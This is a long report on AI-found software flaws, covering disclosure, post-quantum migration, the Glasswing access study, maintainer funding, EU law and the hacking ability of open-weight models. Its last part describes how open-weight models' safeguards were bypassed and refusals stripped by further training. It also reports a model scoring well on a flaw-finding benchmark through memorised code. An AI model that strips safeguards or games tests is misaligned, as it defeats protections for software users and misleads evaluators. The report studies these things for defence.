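Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used algorithm may have no single owner to report it to, and users may need years to replace the algorithm, far longer than any ordinary disclosure deadline.

| | Flaw in code | Weakness in a deployed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the finder can tell | The maintainer | Designers, standards bodies, governments and large suppliers |
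| How others can check it | Run the reproducer | Run the full attack on test keys, or have experts check the mathematics |
| The remedy | A corrected version of the program | A different algorithm in every affected product |
| Earlier encrypted messages | Usually safe unless the flaw exposed them or their keys | Attackers who recorded them may be able to read them later |
| When to publish | After a fix or an agreed deadline | No settled rule |

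HAWK falls between the two because it had known designers but no users. Anthropic could give the designers a few weeks' notice and then publish everything, but the December weaknesses cannot be handled so simply.

The delay is more harmful because an adversary can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical. No later update can protect the stored copy. This matters most for long-lived secrets. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to protect some information for 75 years or more, whereas few people would mind if someone read their shopping history that far in the future.

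A group of 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in late November 2026 to help with these decisions. Otto (2026) reported its launch, amid online speculation about AI breakthroughs, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The group advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects. It cannot make a company disclose anything, but it gives people who find a break an alternative to going to a government.

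### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

The two main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which provides digital signatures. Key agreement is easier to upgrade than signatures, because a browser and a server can use the new method as soon as both support it. Many browsers and servers use a hybrid, which combines an old method with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

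Signatures take longer to switch. A browser trusts a website because a chain of signatures links the site's certificate to one of the root certificates the browser already accepts. An attacker who can forge signatures for even one of those roots can impersonate a website, however strong the site's own certificate is. Valsorda therefore points out that the switch protects users only once their browsers no longer trust any vulnerable root. Where ML-DSA isn't ready, the NSA accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys or a larger elliptic curve for now.

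*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the main American deadlines. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and federal agencies must finish moving to them by 2030, five years earlier than planned. The NSA also told operators to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update.

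The new standards avoid the December weaknesses, but their long-term security is less certain. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them efficient but may also help attackers. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that using it against even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks that were already impractical.

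The result matters because enlarging the structured parts of the lattice would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead become stronger by using more parts of the same size, so the result does not directly threaten them. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the standards over the long run.

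Valsorda found the result somewhat reassuring because it suggests that AI companies are examining the new standards and have found nothing worse. How reassuring it is depends on how hard they looked. CIRG asked the companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attempts and how much effort they spent on each.

CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards now, because a much smaller quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves. It advises using hybrids, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and making algorithms easy to replace. It also wants NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST already has a signature standard, SLH-DSA, that does not use lattices, but its signatures are much larger. For key agreement, NIST chose a non-lattice backup called HQC in 2025 and expected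 to finish its standard in 2027.

Green argued in July (quoted in Willison, 2026) that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its algorithms. The case of HAWK supports this view, but users may have to replace the older algorithms sooner than they had planned.

The migration also gives open-source maintainers more work. They have to write, test and release code for the new algorithms before anyone downstream can install it, and mistakes in that code can make even a sound algorithm unsafe.

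## Early model access, money and legal duties for defenders

Software companies and maintainers could get ahead of attackers if they got stronger AI models first and used them to find and repair flaws in their own code. The advantage lasts only until a comparable model is available to everyone, and most of that time goes on writing, releasing and installing fixes. Organisations took an average of 74 days to repair a serious known flaw in 2025, so a head start of a few months is quickly used up.

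### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried the idea on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code. The partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, but did not name them. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

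Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model, and $4 million in donations. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and its Alpha-Omega project received $2.5 million of the donations, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

Chinese and Russian companies could not take part. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate. Independent bug bounty researchers did not get the model either.

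By June many partners were using the model to write patches and to check new code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In August Anthropic widened access by letting business customers scan their code with the newer Mythos 5, but not instruct it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting people instruct a model directly. A customer who receives only a list of flaws or a suggested patch cannot ask for an attack. This safeguard is weaker for open-source code, because anyone can copy a project and scan it as their own, and a precise description of a flaw also helps attackers.

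Security workers who need to use a model directly can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the blocks on Anthropic's less capable models for vetted organisations. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Socket, the security company that published Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026), says it joined the first group in OpenAI's scheme along with Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. All four are security companies that examine other people's code, whereas most of Glasswing's launch partners make software that others depend on. OpenAI's choice of companies may bring more help to small projects, which have no security team to use a model. Trail of Bits already works with OpenAI to write fixes for such projects through Patch the Planet.

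### Mosk's study of Glasswing

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used the uneven access to Mythos Preview to estimate its effects. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws listed only in China's national database, and matched each to the companies whose products it affects. Vendors' acknowledgements, bounty pages and notes on code changes identified a finder for 73% of the CVEs. The date each attack first became public came from catalogues kept by CISA and the security company VulnCheck.

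The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the partners' monthly disclosures with the change at similar firms that had no access. The main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026. It sets the twelve launch partners (Mosk counts Anthropic as one) and IBM against 267 Chinese firms, using this equation:

log(1 + disclosures) = firm's usual level + month's general level + β × access

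Access equals 1 once a firm has the model and 0 before. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, so disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. Partners had each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, so the estimate implies about 36 more a month.

| Comparison | Last month | Estimated rise in partners' disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | September 2026 | 120% |
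| The same, leaving out Google | September 2026 | 100% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms Mosk identified by name | September 2026 | 90% |
| Chinese firms and nine Russian ones | September 2026 | 120% |
| 26 large firms from other countries, mostly American | May 2026 | 40% |
| Chinese firms, pretending the launch was in April 2025 | September 2025 | none |

The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the number that an attacker could exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. Flaws that people can identify only by understanding the software's purpose, such as missing permission checks, increased about as much as those that a crash or other automatic test can confirm.

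Mosk found no sign that repairs slowed. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, records when it reported each one and when the vendor fixed it. Relative to other vendors, partners took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also shipped fixes for partners' flaws as quickly as before, with a median of one day.

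Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, or about two thirds. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the total grew. In a typical month, attackers went on to exploit about 6.5 of the partners' new flaws within three months. With approximate totals for all thirteen firms:

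before access: 6.5 ÷ 379 = 1.7%

after a 120% rise in disclosures: 6.5 ÷ 834 = 0.8%

This is still good news, because publishing hundreds of extra flaws could have given attackers new targets, and there is no evidence that attackers used them. But it does not show that defenders prevented any attacks. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners' products, but exploitation is too rare for them to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

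Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely to be active as before. Some of the decline may come from a gradual shift that began in 2025. The decline is also small in absolute terms. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on partners' code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Their extra reports elsewhere come to perhaps 30 a month in total, so displaced researchers cannot explain much of the surge in reports to open-source projects.

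### How much of the rise came from access

Anthropic chose partners that were large, American and already good at security. The method allows for their higher starting level, but it assumes that without Mythos their disclosures would have grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms'. The trends before the launch and the test with a false launch date both support this assumption. But the two groups differ a great deal. Five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for two thirds of the flaws in the Chinese group, and most of the 267 firms publish nothing in a typical month.

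Chinese firms also follow different disclosure rules. Since 2021 they have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. If officials had begun holding back more flaws in April 2026, the partners' rise would look larger than it was. Mosk checked for this and found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month, up from 46. The Chinese total is still too low for May to July, because VulDB, an independent organisation that issues many of the CVEs for Chinese products, issued far fewer in those months for reasons that seem unrelated.

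Comparing the partners with 26 large firms outside China avoids the problem of different rules, but the estimated rise is only 40% and less certain. Most of the difference from the Chinese comparison is due to timing. The 26-firm comparison stops in May, before any of those firms could have joined, and the partners were also only 27% and 68% ahead of the Chinese firms in their first two months of access. The larger effects appeared from June onwards, when better public models were also arriving. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from about 28 disclosures a month to more than 700 between June and September, a steeper rise than at any partner. It may have joined in the expansion or used other tools.

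Access to Mythos clearly increased what the partners found, but the figure of 120% probably overstates the effect. The record of who found the flaws also supports this. The average partner's own teams found about 4 of its published flaws a month before access and 32 after, which is the best evidence that the model helped. But those finds account for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a more generous count. Much of the rest came from outsiders, mostly people who had no credited finds in 2024. Some may work for other partners, but many were probably using public AI tools.

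Nobody can tell from a rise in disclosures how many flaws remain, because the total in a product is unknown and new code adds more. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, most of them still unpublished, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. The finding that repairs did not slow down is based only on flaws that vendors had fixed and published, so a large backlog of unrepaired flaws could have built up unnoticed.

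Volunteer projects are likely to gain less than these companies did. Microsoft and Google can move paid engineers onto repairs and decide when to release the fixes. The Linux Foundation, the only partner that exists to support open-source projects, averaged 9 disclosures a month before the launch, 13 in the next two months and between 9 and 10 after that. Those figures evidently exclude the Linux kernel, which has far more, so they are a poor measure of open source as a whole. Anthropic's reports to 680 projects are a better guide, and maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the reported flaws by November.

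### Scans that maintainers ask for

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October 2026, is a free service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that sign up. It skips human review because, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people could not check the models' findings fast enough. Maintainers receive the models' reports by email, with steps to reproduce each flaw and sometimes a patch, and have to assess the reports themselves.

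Participating projects can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as hostile, how it should rate severity and what kind of patch they want. They can also pause the reports or leave. An unreviewed report has no 90-day deadline, but one may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw and tells the project.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that outside testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 suitable for Anthropic's normal disclosure process, 11 real but already known or duplicated, and 1 wrong. curl's developers later accepted only 5 of 45 findings as vulnerabilities. Anthropic concedes that the reports can exaggerate severity or be wrong about what a project assumes about its users. A project's developers notice such mistakes, but an outside tester may not.

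According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for established, widely used projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. This rule is sensible because unreviewed findings would only add to an overworked maintainer's load, but it also means that the projects struggling most have to find help elsewhere.

The Apache Software Foundation, home to hundreds of open-source projects, did more to prepare. Its security team asked projects to write threat models, documents describing which parts of the software matter most, who is trusted and which problems are someone else's responsibility. The committees that run 75 projects took part, covering more than 180 repositories, each holding the code for a project or part of one. The team checked each threat model against the code, then scanned 230 repositories with Mythos 5 over three days in August 2026.

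The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the AI model spent less effort rediscovering decisions that the project had already documented. Each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. Reports go privately to the project concerned and list the findings that are most urgent in real use first, so that volunteers don't spend time on severe flaws in code that nobody reaches. The foundation says there were few false positives, but gives no count of findings or fixes. Even so, the method addresses the weakness that curl found in OSS Scanner, since a written threat model gives an AI system some of the context it otherwise lacks.

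### Money, engineers and a government clearinghouse

Other programmes pay for people. GitHub started its Secure Open Source Fund in late 2024 with $1.25 million, enough to give 125 projects $10,000 each, and it also offers them security training. Alpha-Omega pays for security staff and audits at important projects and foundations, and it supplied the template for Apache's threat models. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers triage and fix flaws found by AI, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

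In August Anthropic added a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that patch open-source projects, automate that work or try to rule out whole classes of flaw. The fund consists entirely of credits for Anthropic's models.

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced in June, supplies engineers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that each member company lends one to ten engineers and pays a fee. The engineers remove duplicates, confirm that each flaw is real, and send the maintainers a patch to review. Anyone who wants Akrites' help with a flaw must also supply a patch. After two months, Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. That share is much higher than Anthropic has seen among its own findings, presumably because Akrites collects reports from many finders with similar tools.

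The US government runs its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. The White House created it under an executive order and launched it in July 2026, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it (*AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). It works inside VINCE, an existing website where finders, vendors and government staff coordinate reports. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a tool from August that identifies duplicate reports and helps staff validate the rest. CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement private efforts rather than replace them, according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

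Little else is known about what Gold Eagle has done, and the government seems to have published no count of the flaws Gold Eagle has handled or helped to fix. The law firm K&L Gates notes in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that, as of late July, the government had not explained how companies could take part, how it would protect confidential reports or how it would set priorities. Confidentiality matters because a central store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for spies. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry, and that there was "no reason to recreate any of this".

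| Source of help | What it supplies | What maintainers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner | Free scans and unreviewed reports, some with patches | Triage, repair and release |
| Apache's scans | Scans based on a threat model, with draft patches | Write the threat model, assess findings, review patches and release |
| GitHub's fund | $10,000 and training | Everything, with more time and knowledge |
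| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Grants, paid staff and tools | Varies with the grant |
| Akrites | Engineers, checked reports and patches | Review patches and release |
| Gold Eagle | Duplicate removal and help with validation | Repair and release |

None of this helps much when a project has nobody left to review patches. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of both OpenSSF and Akrites, estimated that 16% to 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. Robinson has made finding new maintainers for them a personal mission.

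### What the money buys

Credits pay for drafting patches and for finding vulnerabilities, which is already the cheap part of the work. Only cash or lent staff can give a maintainer more hours. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed for a security engineer, GitHub's $10,000 would pay for about 139 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. The $12.5 million in grants would pay for about 87 engineers for a year.

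A rough estimate of the work shows how far that goes. Between May and November Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, or some 7,700 a year. If each takes two to eight hours to triage, the yearly cost is:

7,700 × 2 hours × $72 ≈ $1.1 million

7,700 × 8 hours × $72 ≈ $4.4 million

Suppose that half the reports lead to a fix, and that writing, testing, backporting and releasing each one takes a 40-hour week:

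3,850 × 40 hours × $72 ≈ $11.1 million

The total is $12 million to $15.5 million a year, so the entire grant would cover about one year of reports from a single finder. The 40 hours are a guess, and good draft patches could reduce them considerably. But many other people are also sending reports, and someone new to a project needs time to learn the code before the maintainers can rely on them.

These sums are small for the companies involved. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat say they are putting $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into Lightwell, a service that repairs the versions of open-source packages that large customers use. The $5 billion is 400 times the March grants. Red Hat says it coordinates its fixes with the upstream projects, so some of the benefit should reach everyone, but the banks and other paying customers decide what Lightwell works on.

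### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Grants are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, imposes legal duties on manufacturers. It covers nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU, including those from foreign companies. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act applies, manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, list the components inside them, and provide free security updates for at least five years in most cases. They are also responsible for the open-source code they include in their products. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

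The duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026 (TNW, 2026). A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies.

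The Act does not treat someone as a manufacturer if they publish free software without making a business of it, or only contribute code to someone else's project. After open-source groups protested against an early draft, lawmakers created a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software it helps develop. Authorities cannot fine stewards. The article that sets out their duties applies from December 2027.

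In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the reporting system as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Companies would file reports under several laws through a single entry point run by ENISA. This would reduce paperwork for manufacturers but give maintainers no extra help.

Maintainers could gain most from the Act's requirement that manufacturers report any flaw they find in an open-source component to whoever maintains it, and share the code for any fix they have written. FFmpeg's volunteers asked Google for much the same thing. A company that has to support a product for five years also has a practical reason to get its fix accepted upstream, since otherwise it must reapply the fix to every new version of the component.

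The same duties may also bring maintainers more requests. Manufacturers have to take care in choosing components, and the easiest way to show care is to send the maintainer a questionnaire. After the Log4Shell flaw of December 2021, a large company that had no contract with curl emailed Stenberg questions about a logging library curl does not use and asked for answers within 24 hours. An exploited flaw in a library as common as curl could now trigger 24-hour legal deadlines for thousands of companies at once, and many would probably write to the same seven people. Such cases should be rare because attackers exploit so few flaws, but the component checks will affect far more projects from the end of 2027.

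The timing is awkward for maintainers because the duty that creates urgent questions for them started fifteen months before the duty that requires companies to share fixes. The Act does not require manufacturers to pay maintainers for answering, though a maintainer without a contract is free to ignore the questions.

### Users who profit and do not pay

Many maintainers object that none of these programmes changes the basic arrangement. Companies earn money from products that contain open-source code, and most contribute nothing to its upkeep. In 2024 the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that companies would spend $8.8 trillion if each had to write its own replacement for the open-source software it uses, while writing that software once would cost about $4 billion. Each company has little reason to pay, because it receives the same fixes whether it pays or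 not.

curl's July break was an unplanned test of this, since only paying customers were sure of support, and it brought in no new ones. A month may be too short for a large company to notice the pause and approve a contract. Lightwell's customers show that banks will pay a great deal for repairs when they are worried enough. They are buying guaranteed fixes for their own systems from a large supplier, and a volunteer with one library has nothing comparable to sell.

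## How well open-weight models find and exploit flaws

Early access gives defenders a head start that ends once a comparable open-weight model comes out. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most 2026 estimates of this lag for cybersecurity fall between four and eight months.

### How far behind they are

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines security benchmarks into one score. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). It scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

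Such a lag is the time from the first date on which a closed model reached the open model's score to a chosen end date, so a later end date gives a longer lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although its score was the same. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago" (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*), apparently counting back from October. If so, the lag was only about five months when Z.ai released the weights in late August.

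A one-month range understates the uncertainty. Closed models improve in jumps with flat stretches between them, so a small error in a score can move the matching date by months. Lbath and colleagues fitted trends to twelve security benchmarks and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares individual models. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 separate security tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier for most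 of 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 70 separate security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
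| US government assessment | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI's security index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Twelve security benchmarks | several | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | the best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

The fifth and sixth rows differ by a factor of two. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the general figure of four months. One likely reason for the longer lag in security is that in April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and open-weight developers then had to catch up. Raschka's figure is also low because it counts only closed models that the public can use, and so excludes restricted ones such as Mythos Preview.

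Open-weight models sometimes lag less in security than they do overall. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February in security, but only one from December 2025 overall. A general index averages many skills, and open-weight models trail by about seven months on some that are unrelated to security, such as reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

Open-weight models may be catching up partly by training on the outputs of closed models. The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

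### From finding a flaw to attacking a network

Open-weight models are closest to the frontier at finding and reproducing flaws. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium severity or higher and some about 40 years old. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported flaws in one company's production code in October, and 94.5% of its reports proved true.

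Tests that use well-known code can overstate how well a model finds flaws. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect a planted change, but this does not help it find flaws that were already in the original. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so the problem affects absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

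Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models reproduce known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. The difference is about eleven of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks. A high score does not mean that a model finds many new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a case in which 759 raw crashes yielded nine confirmed zero-days.

Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than finding one, and the gap was wider on this task. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 78.0%, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit on a scale of 0 to 16, with full marks for making the program run code of the attacker's choice.

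Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same benchmark, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the most advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |

CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a higher score, about 9.8, but it took the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the older of the two Mythos models. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

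These results do not show that GLM-5.3 can take over an ordinary user's browser. The Japanese test ran V8 alone, without the sandbox that confines it inside Chrome, and a model may have seen published analyses of old flaws during training. A test on Firefox is more worrying. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but that users could not yet install as an update. Although working from a fix is easier than finding a zero-day, the model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed a single click from the victim.

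A full intrusion also requires moving between machines, recovering from mistakes and reaching a goal. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks of this kind. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

On 8 December, AISI published a stronger result in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports attack attempts on three new simulated networks with better security than AISI's earlier ones, including real-time antivirus software. On one, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder network, and neither model completed the hardest.

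Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but they show that a downloadable model can now do this. In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, so the lag here was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held. Anthropic has since built stronger models than Mythos 5.

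### What better software and more computing can add

GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16 in the Japanese institute's first test, well below the older GLM-5.2's score. In 32 of the 41 tasks, the model submitted nothing for scoring. The testers changed how their software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step. GLM-5.3's score then rose to 8.34.

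The same changes raised GLM-5.2 only from 2.80 to 3.37. Better software brought out an ability that GLM-5.3 already had and GLM-5.2 lacked. Microsoft's MDASH system also gained eight points on CyberGym without changing models. A low score for an open-weight model is therefore weak reassurance, since attackers can keep adjusting the software around it for as long as they like.

They can also simply try more often. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

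1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 3% of the time needs five attempts to match one attempt by a model that succeeds 14% of the time, but it may still be much cheaper. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, AISI put the cost at $0.28 for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Claude, using the developers' list prices. At that ratio, about 45 attempts with the weaker model cost as much as one with the stronger model, and they give a 75% chance of at least one success.

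Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to fail in the same way each time. Repeating an attempt also doesn't help when the chance of success is practically zero. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps in its earlier simulated network. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19, but the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when it came out.

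Extra computing therefore helps most with finding flaws and building single attacks, where a test can immediately show whether an attempt worked. It helps less with long intrusions, though even these now cost little. AISI's successful attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

### Safeguards after the weights are public

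Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and conceded that it could not control the model after that, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company can still monitor customers of its own online service, but it cannot monitor or recall private copies.

So far, open-weight models have had few safeguards for attackers to remove. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this comparison, but others found much the same. Irregular saw no refusals when it tested GLM-5.3, nor did AISI when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused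 none of the offensive security tasks it was given by SaferAI, a non-profit. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied when asked again.

Stronger refusals alone would not last long, because further training can remove them. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to build safeguards that survive such training by training models against simulated attempts to restore dangerous knowledge, including knowledge about hacking. The safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, could defeat defences of this type.

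Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered texts related to biological threats from the training data of a fairly small model. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, but it could still use the information when somebody included it in the prompt.

Filtering is probably less effective for hacking, which relies on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), but AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5. An unfiltered version might have been more dangerous, but filtering did not keep the model below the level of the best closed models in June.

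GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, although Z.ai built both from the same base model and says that every gain came from later training. So someone with enough computing power and suitable training exercises could probably restore much of the capability a developer had held back. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk.

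### Comparing the lag with repair time
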